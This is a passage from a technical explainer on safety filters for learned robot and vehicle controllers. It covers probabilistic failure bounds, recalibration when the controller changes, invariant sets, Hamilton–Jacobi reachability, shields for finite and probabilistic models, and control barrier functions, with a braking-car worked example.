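If the probability of failure is at most 1 in 10,000 per cycle and there are ten cycles a second, the summed bound reaches 1 after 10,000 cycles, or about 17 minutes. After that it is uninformative, because no probability exceeds 1. The actual risk may be lower. If each cycle failed independently with a probability of exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one failure in 17 minutes would be 63%. It would be lower still if failures clustered, for example because one bad calibration affected thousands of cycles.

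To keep the summed failure probability below 1% for an hour, the filter needs a bound of about 1 in 3.6 million per cycle. If cycles were independent, about 300 hours of testing without a failure would support this bound at 95% confidence. But cycles a tenth of a second apart share most of their sensor errors, so 300 hours provide much less evidence than the same number of independent cycles would.

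Wan and colleagues avoid this sum by using a single bound on the probability that the state estimate's error exceeds its stated limit at any time during the run. If the filter then applies a fixed rule that is safe for every state within that limit of the estimate, all the statistical risk comes from the estimate.

Some learned filters have a weaker guarantee. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) limits the long-run share of cycles in which the proposer's commands violate a learned safety margin. At 10 cycles per second, even a share of 1 in 10,000 would allow one violation every 17 minutes on average. The machine may recover from such a violation, but the guarantee doesn't limit the probability of an accident during a run.

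### Error bounds that depend on the controller

Replacing the proposer preserves the guarantee only if the filter's error bounds are valid for every proposer, and many statistical bounds aren't. Conformal prediction, a common method for setting such bounds, takes errors from past runs and chooses a margin that a new error will exceed with at most a given probability. This works if the new run comes from the same conditions as the old ones, but a different proposer changes the conditions.

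*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) constructs an example in which this makes a filter dangerous. A system must keep a quantity *x* at or above zero. The filter's model is $\dot x = u$, but the real system follows $\dot x = -(1+x)u$, so a positive command lowers *x* instead of raising it. Suppose engineers record one-second runs with the constant command −1, starting from values of *x* spread evenly between 0 and 1. Every run is safe because *x* only grows, and the model error stays below 6.3 in 95% of them.

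A filter with a margin of 6.3 requires a command of at least 6.3 when *x* reaches zero, so that *x* wouldn't fall even if the model were wrong by that much. In the real system, a command of 6.3 makes *x* fall at a rate of 6.3, which immediately violates the requirement. The model error is now 12.6, twice the margin. A model with the wrong sign is an extreme case, but in general the margin determines the commands and therefore the error.

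Other road users or robots can have the same effect. In *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025), Binny and Dixit point out that when a controller becomes more cautious, the agents around it react differently, so the old data no longer describe them. Both papers respond by collecting new data and recalibrating after each change of controller. Wan and colleagues name *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) as an example of a certificate that depends on the runs of one particular control loop. With such a filter, a new proposer needs at least new calibration data. A hard limit on sensor error avoids this problem if it holds in every state a new proposer might reach.

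An update can also change the filter by accident. If the proposer and the filter get obstacle positions from the same neural network, retraining that network also changes the filter's state estimate. Gao and colleagues therefore include sufficiently independent failure modes among the conditions for this architecture to work, along with valid constraints and timely checks.

### Changing the proposer in practice

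Reinforcement learning is a good test of whether the proposer can be replaced safely, because the proposer changes throughout training. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the filter knows the exact state and never accepts an unsafe command, the machine stays safe under any sequence of policies a learning algorithm produces. The same filter can be used with any number of policies as long as the machine's dynamics and the definition of failure stay the same.

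The test used a simulated car that had to reach a goal among pillars or drive fast circles between walls. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by the fallback, and accepted the action if the car would come to a safe stop. It allowed no violations in five training runs on each task. A second filter relied on a neural network's estimate of which states are safe. It allowed some violations, though fewer than two training methods without a filter. Both filters were used with the same learning algorithm, so the difference between their results came from the filters.

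A poor proposer still reduces performance, because the fallback takes over whenever the filter refuses a command. In earlier studies cited by Oh and colleagues, policies trained without regard to a filter kept attempting unsafe actions, and the machine kept switching between the proposer's commands and the filter's corrections. Training with the filter in place can prevent much of this. In theory, such training does not reduce long-run performance if the filter never refuses a safe command, and in the experiments the filtered policies earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots learn a competitive game with the same filter they will use afterwards, and their policies learn to avoid unnecessary corrections.

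A replacement network that has never trained with the filter may have the same safety bound as the one it replaces but trigger the fallback far more often. Engineers still have to test how well each new version performs its task.

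## Forward-invariant sets

All of these guarantees require the filter to identify states from which the machine can still avoid a violation. A car travelling at 10 m/s, 5 m from the obstacle, has not hit it yet, but it needs 10 m to stop.

The filter therefore has to keep the state in a safe set, a part of the allowed set in which some available command always keeps the system. For a car moving forwards, this set is given by the stopping-distance condition *d* ≥ *v*²/10. With the function

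$$h(d,v) = d - \frac{v^2}{10},$$

the safe set consists of the states where *h* is zero or positive. The value of *h* is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. At 10 m/s it is 0.5 m if the gap is 10.5 m, and −5 m if the gap is 5 m.

### Nagumo's condition

To prove that a system stays in such a set, one doesn't have to follow every trajectory. A system that moves continuously can only leave through the boundary. It stays inside if, at every boundary point, its direction of motion points into the set or along the edge. Nagumo proved this in 1942. Let κ be the controller in use and let the state change at the rate *f*(*x*, κ(*x*)). The set is forward-invariant exactly when

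$$\nabla h(x)\cdot f(x,\kappa(x)) \ge 0 \quad\text{wherever } h(x)=0 .$$

The left side is the rate at which *h* changes as the system moves. For the car, this rate is −*v* − *vu*/5. Full braking (*u* = −5) is the only safe command for a moving car on the boundary. It makes the rate zero, so the car moves along the boundary and stops just as it reaches the obstacle. Coasting makes the rate −*v*, and half braking makes it −*v*/2, so both take the car out of the set.

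In Wabersich and colleagues' version, *h* must be smooth and its gradient must not vanish on the boundary. Otherwise an unsafe system can pass the test. For example, *h* = *x*³ correctly describes the set *x* ≥ 0. If *x* falls at a constant rate, it leaves the set at *x* = 0, but the rate of change of *h* there is zero, which satisfies the inequality.

The theorem also has no general counterpart for systems that move in discrete steps, because a single step can take the state from inside the set to outside it. The car leaves the set this way if it coasts for a tenth of a second from 10.5 m. A digital filter therefore has to check where each command will take the state by the end of the cycle, even when the state is not yet on the boundary.

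### The largest controllable set

Nagumo's condition applies to one fixed controller. If the fallback brakes at only 2.5 m/s², the car needs *v*²/5 metres to stop, so the set *d* ≥ *v*²/10 is not forward-invariant under that fallback, but the smaller set *d* ≥ *v*²/5 is. A set is control invariant if, from each of its states, some sequence of available commands keeps the system inside. The set *d* ≥ *v*²/10 is control invariant whatever controller the car uses, because full braking is available.

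Many sets are control invariant. The states in which the car is parked form one, but a filter that used it would never let the car move. The union of two control invariant sets is also control invariant, because from any state in the union the system can follow the commands that keep it in whichever set contains that state. The allowed set therefore has a largest control invariant subset, which contains every state from which the machine can avoid a violation forever. For the forward-moving car, this subset is *d* ≥ *v*²/10, since no command stops the car in a shorter distance. A filter that uses a smaller set will refuse some safe commands.

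For most machines, nobody can write this set down by hand. Wabersich and colleagues compare several methods on an inverted pendulum, a 2 kg weight on a one-metre rod. The pendulum must stay within 0.3 radians (17°) of upright and turn no faster than 0.6 radians per second. Its motor can apply at most 3 N·m of torque. At an angle θ, gravity exerts a torque of 20 sin θ N·m, so the motor can hold the pendulum still only up to about 0.15 radians. A pendulum at rest at 0.2 radians is in the allowed set, but the motor cannot stop it from falling.

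### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the largest set directly. Let ℓ(*x*) be the safety margin in state *x*, positive inside the allowed set and negative outside. For the car, the margin is the gap *d*. Each sequence of commands produces a trajectory with a smallest margin somewhere along it. The value *V*(*x*) is the best that any sequence can make of this smallest margin:

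$$V(x)=\sup_{u(\cdot)}\;\inf_{t\ge 0}\;\ell(x(t)).$$

If *V*(*x*) is negative, no sequence of commands prevents a violation. The states with *V*(*x*) ≥ 0 form the largest control invariant set. For the forward-moving car, *V* is the same function as *h*.

A program can't try every command sequence, so it solves an equation that *V* satisfies at every state:

$$0=\min\Big\{\ell(x)-V(x),\;\max_{u}\,\nabla V(x)\cdot f(x,u)\Big\}.$$

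Either the present margin ℓ is the smallest on the best trajectory, or the best command keeps *V* constant. The program lays a grid over the states and starts with *V* = ℓ at every point. It then lowers *V* wherever even the best command leads to a lower value, and repeats this until the values stop changing. The filter looks up *V* and allows proposed commands while it is above a small threshold. At the threshold, the filter switches to the command that raises *V* fastest or, if none raises it, lowers it least. For the pendulum, a grid of 101 by 201 points took about a minute on a laptop, and a threshold of 0.02 allowed for numerical error.

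The memory and computation required grow exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per dimension, a grid has 10,000 cells in two dimensions and 10<sup>12</sup> in six. Storing one four-byte number per cell in the six-dimensional grid takes four terabytes. A quadrotor with twelve state variables would need 10<sup>24</sup> cells.

A neural network can represent *V* without a grid, but a trained network may be wrong anywhere, and the set it describes may not be invariant. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) therefore verifies the network after training. A solver has to prove that every state the network marks as safe is allowed, and that one step of a fixed fallback from any marked state leads to another marked state. If the solver finds a counterexample, training resumes with that counterexample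 included. Single counterexamples give the network little information about the shape of the problem, so the researchers use randomised decision trees to locate whole regions of violations and train on samples from those regions.

The table gives their averages over three random initialisations. The third column is the share of safe states that the verified network marks as safe. A state counts as safe if the fallback avoids a violation for 100 simulated steps.

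| System | State variables | Safe states certified | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 97.4% | 2 minutes |
| Unicycle | 3 | 94.6% | 21 minutes |
| Model racing car | 4 | 61.6% | 29 minutes |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 45.0% | 33 minutes |
| Robot arm | 6 | 69.9% | 29 minutes |

An earlier training method certified 49.0% for the arm in over two hours, and did not finish the racing car within the two-and-a-half-hour limit. Certifying six dimensions in half an hour is a big improvement on a grid, but the certified sets leave out a lot. They are also measured against what one fallback can do, and the largest controllable set may be larger still. The solver checks a neural network that approximates how the machine moves under the fallback, and the guarantee holds only if this approximation is exact throughout the certified set. Clement and colleagues suggest verifying with a margin to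 cover the approximation error.

The researchers tested the racing car's filter in five simulated runs with random obstacles. On its own, the path-following proposer collided in all five runs, and the fallback collided in four. With the filter there were no collisions, although it intervened 58% of the time on average. The certificate relies on the fallback, but the proof covers only states inside the certified set, and its model keeps the corridor's width constant, whereas obstacles narrow a real corridor. The filter also braked whenever the car was predicted to leave the certified set, and the proof does not cover this braking. The test therefore can't separate the effect of the certificate from that of the braking, and five runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 45%. The researchers also drove a physical one-tenth-scale car around six obstacles on a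 previously unseen track.

### Simulating the fallback

A filter can test one state at a time instead of using a description of the whole set. The designer needs a fallback and a small backup set already known to be forward-invariant under that fallback, such as the parked positions of the car or the circling flight of the F-16s. The filter predicts the state at the end of the cycle and simulates the fallback from there. It approves the command if every state on the simulated path is allowed and the path reaches the backup set within a fixed horizon.

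The states that pass this test form a safe set, because the remainder of a checked path still passes.

The size of this set depends on the horizon and the fallback. The car takes two seconds to stop from 10 m/s, so with a one-second horizon the filter would refuse every command that leads to a speed above 5 m/s, even with the obstacle a kilometre away. If the fallback only brakes, the filter will also refuse commands after which the car could still steer around the obstacle.

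In return, each check requires only one simulation, which is feasible even for systems far too large for a grid. Wabersich and colleagues cite a comparison in which a well-designed fallback and backup set gave nearly the same set as Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. They also describe a racing drone that used this method to stay inside a geofence at 100 km/h, using only its onboard sensors and computer.

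### Searching for a safe continuation

A predictive filter doesn't rely on one fixed fallback. In each cycle it searches for a plan of *N* commands that begins as close as possible to the proposal and ends in a small set known to be control invariant:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\lVert u_{\text{prop}}-u_0\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{i+1}=F(x_i,u_i),\;\; x_i\in\mathcal X,\;\; u_i\in\mathcal U,\;\; x_N\in\mathcal S_{\text{end}} .$$

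Here *x*<sub>0</sub> is the present state, *F* predicts the state one step later, 𝒳 is the allowed set, 𝒰 is the set of available commands and 𝒮<sub>end</sub> is the small set where the plan must end. The machine executes *u*<sub>0</sub>, and the filter then solves the problem again from the new state. If there was a solution at the start and the model is correct, there is a solution at every later step, because the filter can take the rest of the old plan and add a command that keeps the system in the end set. The machine doesn't have to enter the end set, as long as it always has a plan that would take it there.

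With a longer horizon, more states have a safe plan, and the set of these states approaches the largest controllable one. In the pendulum test, the proposer applied full torque in alternating directions for six seconds. Of the practical filters, a predictive filter with a 20-step horizon, or one second, changed the commands least, and one with a two-step horizon changed them most. However, the 20-step filter needed several orders of magnitude more computation than the other methods. A disturbance can also push the system into a state that has no safe plan. Engineers often handle this by letting the solver violate the constraints at a high penalty. The filter then always has a command to execute, but the system is not guaranteed to return to safety.

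Wabersich and colleagues also computed what a filter could do if given all future proposals in advance. It overrode the proposer for about two seconds and then left every command unchanged, and it made far less correction overall than any practical filter. The differences among the practical filters were small by comparison. So a filter that changes each command as little as possible may still change a lot over a whole run.

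### Shields for finite models

If a model has finitely many states and actions, a program can find the largest safe set by elimination. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, treat the problem as a game in which the controller picks an action and the environment picks any of the next states that the action allows. The program proceeds as follows:

1. Remove every state that violates the requirement.
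2. In each remaining state, cross out every action that could lead to a removed state.
3. Remove every state that has no actions left.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

The states that remain form the largest safe set, and the actions that remain are the ones a shield can permit.

In a simplified model, a car's gap is a whole number of cells and its speed is 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per cycle. Each cycle, the car changes its speed by at most one, then moves forward by the new speed. A negative gap is a collision.

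At speed 3, a braking car still moves two cells, so it can't avoid a collision from a gap of 0 or 1. At speed 2, it still moves one cell, so it can't avoid a collision from a gap of 0. The first round removes these three states. At speed 3 with a gap of 2, braking leads to speed 2 with a gap of 0, which the first round removed, and the other actions cause an immediate collision. The second round removes this state, and a third round removes nothing.

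| Speed | Gaps removed in round 1 | Gaps removed in round 2 | Smallest safe gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0 |
| 1 | – | – | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | – | 1 |
| 3 | 0 and 1 | 2 | 3 |

For example, at speed 2 with a gap of 3, the shield permits braking or keeping the same speed but blocks acceleration, which would lead to speed 3 with a gap of 0.

Elimination gives an exact result for the finite model. For a real car, each cell stands for a range of gaps and speeds, so the result is valid only if the model's transitions include everything the car could do from anywhere in the cell. With finer cells, the exponential growth of the grid becomes a problem again.

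Some requirements enlarge the model further. A limit on acceleration or on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, depends on several successive positions. Cano and colleagues prove that if a model records only positions, a shield for a limit on the *k*-th derivative must store the last *k* of them. For jerk, *k* is 3, so a road with 100 positions gives up to a million histories. The standard construction stores one more position, which raises the maximum to 100 million.

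### When every action carries some risk

Now suppose the road is icy, and each attempt to brake works with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the speed unchanged for that cycle. Elimination ignores the probability of failure. Since the brakes could fail every time, it removes every state in which the car is moving, so the shield never lets the car start.

But the risk varies a lot between these states. At speed 1 with a gap of *g* cells, a braking car collides only if the brakes fail *g* + 1 times in a row, which has probability 0.1<sup>*g*+1</sup>. That is 10% for a gap of 0 and 1 in 10,000 for a gap of 3. A useful filter has to distinguish these two cases, so it must limit the probability of leaving the set instead of requiring that the car never leave it.

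This limit also needs a time horizon, because even a small risk in every cycle makes leaving the set almost certain in the long run. Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, therefore look for a set Ω such that, from every state in it, some control rule achieves

$$P(x_k\in\Omega\ \text{for all}\ k=0,\dots,N)\ge 1-\varepsilon .$$

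To find the largest such set, one starts with the allowed set and removes every state from which no rule achieves this probability. Leaving the smaller set now counts as a failure, so one tests the remaining states again, and repeats this until no more states are removed. A guarantee of 99% over 100 cycles becomes much weaker over longer periods. If a machine acts ten times a second and renews the guarantee every 100 cycles, the guaranteed probability of staying inside the set for an hour is 0.99<sup>360</sup>, about 2.7%.

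Hashimoto and colleagues estimate these sets from recorded transitions when the probabilities are unknown. They assume that the transition probabilities are weighted sums of known functions of state and action, with unknown weights, and that engineers can supply an initial safe set. The data used to certify a set must be independent of the data used to find it. For horizons longer than one step, the guarantee applies to a control rule that coordinates its actions over the horizon. A proposer that picks freely from the approved actions at each step may not achieve the guaranteed probability.

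In a Markov decision process (MDP), each action leads to possible next states with given probabilities. With a risk limit of zero, a shield for an MDP can block every unsafe policy and leave every safe one unchanged. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are MDPs in which no shield can do both.

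The proof uses only five states. A coin flip sends the machine to the left or the right. On each side, one action is safe and the other certainly causes a failure. The accepted risk is 50%, so a policy may take the dangerous action on either side but not on both. The shield's decision depends only on which side the machine is on, not on what the policy would do on the other side. If the shield permits the dangerous action on both sides, some policies exceed the limit. If it blocks the action on either side, it interferes with an acceptable policy.

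Heck and colleagues therefore construct "saturated" shields, under which every permitted policy stays within the limit and permitting any more would break it. In the coin example, such a shield might permit the dangerous action only on the left. They build these shields step by step, either from recorded behaviour or between runs while the machine is in use. Loosening the shield during a run would be unsafe, because it could then permit the dangerous action on whichever side the coin landed.

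In one test, a simulated drone delivers a package using a policy that ignores safety and crashes in 24% of runs. With a risk limit of 20%, a zero-risk shield permitted 21% of the policy's choices and the new shield permitted 66%. A common heuristic, which blocks actions that raise the risk by more than a fixed amount, permitted every choice and left the risk at 24%. With a limit of 1%, the new shield permitted only 22% of choices, so most of the extra freedom in this example came from accepting a risk that few operators would tolerate. All of these shields assume that the model's probabilities are known exactly.

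*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), drops that assumption and uses an interval for each probability, computed from samples. The filter assumes the worst values within the intervals. It also keeps a violation budget, the probability of failure that it may still permit. With each action, the proposer must specify how to divide the budget among the possible next states, and the filter checks that the expected total does not exceed the remaining budget. This also handles the coin example, because the proposer has to assign the budget to one side before the coin lands. The guarantee holds however the proposer divides the budget, but an ordinary controller outputs only an action, so designers have to add a component that chooses the division.

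If the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy that follows the filter's rules stays within the risk limit. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested this in three kinds of simulated environment, using intervals that were jointly correct with 95% confidence. Their shields met the limit, while shields that treated estimated probabilities as exact often exceeded it when the number of samples was small or moderate. Each evaluation used only 15 runs with each of three random seeds, so the measured probabilities are rough. With very few samples, the intervals were sometimes too wide for any shield to meet the limit.

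The method assumes that engineers know in advance either which transitions can occur or the smallest probability that any possible transition can have. More data can't remove this assumption, because a transition that never appears in the samples may still be possible.

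## Control barrier functions as the condition for approval

Nagumo's condition restricts the car's commands only on the boundary of the safe set. A filter that enforced it literally would accept any acceleration while *h* is positive and demand full braking as soon as *h* reaches zero. Its commands would jump at the boundary, and on a real machine they may switch rapidly back and forth there, which engineers call chattering. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, avoid this with a condition that applies throughout the safe set and becomes stricter as *h* gets smaller:

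$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

The left side is the rate at which *h* changes in state *x* under command *u*. The designer chooses the function α, which must be strictly increasing and zero at zero. The simplest choice is α(*h*) = γ*h* with a positive constant γ. The function *h* is a control barrier function if, in every safe state, at least one available command meets the condition.

### Why the state can approach the boundary but not cross it

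The condition limits how fast *h* may fall. Far from the boundary, *h* is large, so it may fall quickly, but it may fall only slowly near the boundary and not at all on it.

For α(*h*) = γ*h*, the proof takes one line. Multiply *h* by e<sup>γ*t*</sup> and differentiate:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(e^{\gamma t}h\big) = e^{\gamma t}\big(\dot h+\gamma h\big) \ge 0 .$$

The product *h*(*t*)e<sup>γ*t*</sup> never decreases, so *h* at time *t* is at least *h*(0)e<sup>−γ*t*</sup>, which is never negative if *h* starts at zero or above. With γ = 1 per second and *h* = 10 m at the start, at least 3.7 m remain after one second and 0.5 m after three. For a general α, Ames and colleagues use Nagumo's theorem. On the boundary, α(*h*) is zero, so the condition becomes *ḣ* ≥ 0, which is what the theorem requires. The full theorem also assumes that the filtered command does not change arbitrarily fast with the state,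 so that the equations of motion have a unique solution.

*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) states that the converse also holds under mild assumptions. If some controller keeps a system in a closed and bounded set, and the gradient of *h* is nonzero on the boundary, then *h* meets the barrier condition for some α. Requiring a barrier function therefore doesn't exclude any such set, though a particular α still excludes some safe commands, as the car shows.

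### The braking car

For the car, *h* = *d* − *v*²/10 changes at the rate −*v* − *vu*/5. With α(*h*) = *h*, the condition is

$$-v-\frac{vu}{5}\ge -h, \qquad\text{or}\qquad u\le 5\Big(\frac{h}{v}-1\Big)$$

for a moving car. At 10 m/s this gives the following limits:

| Gap | *h* | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 m | +5 m/s² |
| 20 m | 10 m | 0 |
| 14 m | 4 m | −3 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0 | −5 m/s² |

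Beyond 30 m the filter does not restrict the car, because the engine can't deliver more than 5 m/s². Below 30 m the limit tightens steadily, and it reaches full braking exactly when the car needs all the remaining distance to stop.

As long as *h* is not negative, full braking meets the condition, because it keeps *h* constant and a rate of change of zero is at least −*h*. The filter therefore always has a fallback command within the brake limit.

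At 14 m, a check of the stopping distance at the end of each cycle would let the car coast, because it could do so for another tenth of a second and still stop with 3 m to spare. The barrier filter already requires braking at 3 m/s². It restricts the car more so that braking starts earlier and is gentler, and γ sets how much. Setting γ to 5 lets the car coast until the gap is 12 m but then requires sharp braking, while setting it to 0.5 forbids any acceleration within 30 m.

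Outside the safe set, the condition requires *h* to rise. Ames and colleagues stress in their 2019 overview that if the system can meet the condition there too, the filter will drive it back after a disturbance pushes it out. The car can't meet the condition there, because once *h* is negative, it requires braking harder than 5 m/s².

### The nearest acceptable command

For many machines the command enters the dynamics linearly, in the form *ẋ* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*. The barrier condition is then linear in *u* as well. With

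$$a(x)=g(x)^{\top}\nabla h(x), \qquad b(x)=\nabla h(x)\cdot f(x)+\alpha(h(x)),$$

it reads *a*·*u* + *b* ≥ 0. In a filter that changes each command as little as possible, this inequality and the actuator limits now define the acceptable commands:

$$u_{\text{act}}=\arg\min_{u\in U}\lVert u-u_{\text{prop}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad a(x)\cdot u+b(x)\ge 0 .$$

This is a quadratic program, a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints, and computers solve small ones quickly. Ames and colleagues reported in 2016 that controllers of this form had run 200 to 1,000 times a second on a human-sized walking robot and on scale-model cars.

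If there is only one constraint and the actuators have no limits, no solver is necessary:

$$u_{\text{act}}=u_{\text{prop}}+\max\big(0,\,-(a\cdot u_{\text{prop}}+b)\big)\,\frac{a}{\lVert a\rVert^2}.$$

If the proposal meets the condition, the maximum is zero and the filter leaves the command unchanged. Otherwise, the second term moves the command to the nearest point on the edge of the permitted region. For the moving car, *a* = −*v*/5 and *b* = *h* − *v*, and the formula reduces to the smaller of *u*<sub>prop</sub> and 5(*h*/*v* − 1). At 14 m and 10 m/s, a proposal to coast becomes −3 m/s², and a proposal of −4 m/s² passes unchanged.

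### Lyapunov functions, penalties and potential fields

Control engineers have long used a similar tool, the Lyapunov function, to prove stability. It is zero at a target state and positive elsewhere, and the controller has to make it fall until the system reaches the target. Earlier barrier methods treated safety in a similar way and required *ḣ* ≥ 0 throughout the set, so *h* could never fall. For the car this means −*v* − *vu*/5 ≥ 0, which a moving car can satisfy only by braking fully, even a kilometre from the obstacle. The α term removes this restriction.

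A controller can also combine Lyapunov and barrier functions. In one design by Ames and colleagues, a Lyapunov function measures how far a vehicle is from its set cruising speed, and a barrier function enforces a minimum following distance. A single quadratic program enforces the barrier condition strictly but only penalizes violations of the Lyapunov condition. When the two conditions conflict, the vehicle departs from its set speed to keep its distance.

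*Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame, 2024) classifies penalties in the training reward as soft constraints, which encourage safe behaviour without explicitly guaranteeing it.

Robot designers also use repulsive potential fields, which push the robot away from each obstacle, more strongly as it gets closer. The push acts even if the proposed command is safe, so it would push a robot parked half a metre from a wall, whereas a barrier filter would leave the robot where it is. A basic potential field also depends only on position, so it pushes equally hard on a slow robot and a fast one, and it doesn't ensure that the brakes can deliver the push in time.

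### Limited actuators

The car's *h* works because it includes the car's braking strength. Simpler functions often fail. In their cruise-control example, Ames and colleagues use *h* = *d* − τ*v*, which keeps a gap of τ seconds to the vehicle ahead. Applied to a stationary obstacle with τ = 1 s, this rule lets a car at 10 m/s come within 10 m, where the barrier condition requires braking at 10 m/s², twice what the brakes can do. The rule requires a deceleration of *v*/τ at its boundary, so with τ = 1 s it is a control barrier function only up to 5 m/s. A two-second gap would make it valid up to 10 m/s, but at that speed the car would have to stay 20 m away, twice its stopping distance.

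If the designer knows a good fallback, it can supply the function. With ℓ(*x*) again as the safety margin, and φ(τ, *x*) as the state after the fallback has run for a time τ from *x*, define

$$h(x)=\inf_{\tau\ge 0}\ell(\varphi(\tau,x)),$$

the smallest margin along the fallback's path. With the gap as the margin and full braking as the fallback, the result is *d* − *v*²/10. Ames and colleagues give smoothness conditions under which this *h* is a control barrier function and the fallback meets the barrier condition in every safe state. The actuators can execute the fallback by assumption, so the quadratic program always has a solution.

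The drawback is that the barrier condition needs the gradient of *h*. If there is no formula for *h*, the filter has to simulate the fallback and also calculate how the result would change with each state variable, which takes a lot of computation when there are many variables.

For systems with polynomial dynamics, a program can search in advance for a polynomial *h* that makes certain expressions sums of squares. These expressions encode the barrier condition and the limits of the allowed set. A sum of squares can't be negative, so the condition then holds in every safe state, not only at sampled ones. The search involves products of unknowns, which standard solvers can't handle directly, so the program fixes some unknowns, solves for the others, and alternates between the two groups. Engineers have found barrier functions for lane keeping and adaptive cruise control this way, but the results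 can be conservative.

*A Comprehensive Review on Control Barrier Functions* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) attributes unsolvable quadratic programs to weak actuators, badly designed barrier functions and badly chosen parameters. When the program has no solution, many designs let the solver violate the barrier condition at a penalty, as predictive filters do, and give up the safety proof for that command.

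### Commands that act through higher derivatives

The most obvious barrier function for the car is the gap, *h* = *d*. Its rate of change is −*v*, which does not depend on the commanded acceleration. The barrier condition becomes *v* ≤ α(*d*), which no choice of acceleration can affect at that instant. Position limits on robots generally have this problem, because motors produce forces, and forces change speed before they change position.

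High-order barrier functions differentiate until the command appears. The exponential version in Ames and colleagues' 2019 overview builds a chain of functions with positive constants *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>. For the car, the chain begins with ν<sub>0</sub> = *d* and continues with

$$\nu_1=\dot\nu_0+p_1\nu_0=p_1d-v,\qquad \nu_2=\dot\nu_1+p_2\nu_1=p_1p_2\,d-(p_1+p_2)\,v-u .$$

If ν<sub>1</sub> and the gap both start at zero or above, keeping ν<sub>2</sub> at zero or above prevents ν<sub>1</sub> from becoming negative, which in turn prevents the gap from becoming negative. The filter therefore has to enforce *u* ≤ *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub>*d* − (*p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>)*v*.

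The method can be applied without calculating stopping distances, but it ignores how hard the car can brake. With both constants equal to 1, the filter would require a car at 10 m/s and 14 m from the obstacle to brake at 6 m/s², which is more than the car can manage, even though it could stop within 10 m. With both equal to 2, the filter lets the car coast at the same speed when it is 10 m away and only immediate full braking can prevent a collision. In 2016 Ames and colleagues warned that their construction for higher derivatives may fail when commands have limits, and called the design of barrier functions for this case an open question. The fallback construction is one answer. The *h* it produces for the car depends on both gap and speed, so the chain isn't needed.

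When the actuators are strong enough, the chain is convenient. Ames and colleagues use it on a model of DURUS, a two-legged robot that has to place each foot on a stepping stone and would fall if it missed by a few centimetres. The foot's landing position is a condition on the end of the step, which a filter can't enforce directly. They replace it with two conditions that apply throughout the step. The moving foot must stay inside one circle and outside another. They place the circles so that the foot can only land on the stone. In simulation, the robot crossed stones with varying gaps.

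### Gaps between samples

The proof assumes that the condition holds at every moment, but a digital filter computes a command and keeps applying it until the next cycle. Suppose the car is standing still, 2 cm from the obstacle. At zero speed, *ḣ* is zero for every command, so the condition permits full acceleration of 5 m/s². A filter that reacted instantly would lower the limit as soon as the car began to move. A filter that acts every tenth of a second lets the car accelerate at the full rate for the whole cycle, which is long enough to cover 2.5 cm, so the car hits the obstacle.

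A large γ has a similar effect at speed. With γ = 20 and a gap of 10.2 m at 10 m/s, the acceleration limit is −3 m/s². After braking at that rate for a tenth of a second, the car is 9.2 m from the obstacle, moving at 9.7 m/s, and needs 9.4 m to stop.

One remedy is to add a margin that covers the largest change in the condition during a cycle. For the car with γ = 1, the quantity *ḣ* + *h* can fall by at most 30 m/s per second if the speed never exceeds 10 m/s, so the margin for a tenth of a second is 3 m/s. The filter then requires *ḣ* ≥ −*h* + 3, and the car has to stop coasting at 23 m instead of 20 m. When *h* is below 3 m, no command meets the stricter condition and the filter brakes fully, so the car can't get closer than about 3 m to the obstacle. A margin that depends on the speed and command would be smaller, but the designer would have to derive it. Shortening the cycle also reduces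 the margin proportionally.

The other remedy is to work with discrete steps from the start. If *F*(*x*, *u*) is the state at the end of the cycle, the filter requires

$$h(F(x,u))\ge \beta\,h(x)$$

for some β from 0 up to, but not including, 1. With β = 0 this is the stopping-distance check that opened the discussion of filters. The check is exact at the sampling times, but the filter gives up the linear constraint. Since *h* and *F* are usually nonlinear in the command, the nearest acceptable command may be the solution of a hard optimisation problem with several local optima. Designers also have to make sure that nothing goes wrong between two sampling times, for instance when a fast drone could pass through a thin obstacle within one cycle.

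### An inaccurate model of motion

The filter computes *ḣ* from its model, and the real rate may be different. Suppose that the car's actual acceleration can exceed the commanded one by up to 0.5 m/s², because of a downhill slope or worn brakes. A robust filter assumes the worst case. With the old *h*, the limit drops to 5(*h*/*v* − 1) − 0.5, and at the boundary it is −5.5 m/s², which the brakes can't supply. The designer therefore has to shrink the safe set as well, and count on only 4.5 m/s² of deceleration:

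$$h=d-\frac{v^2}{9},\qquad u\le 4.5\Big(\frac{h}{v}-1\Big)-0.5 .$$

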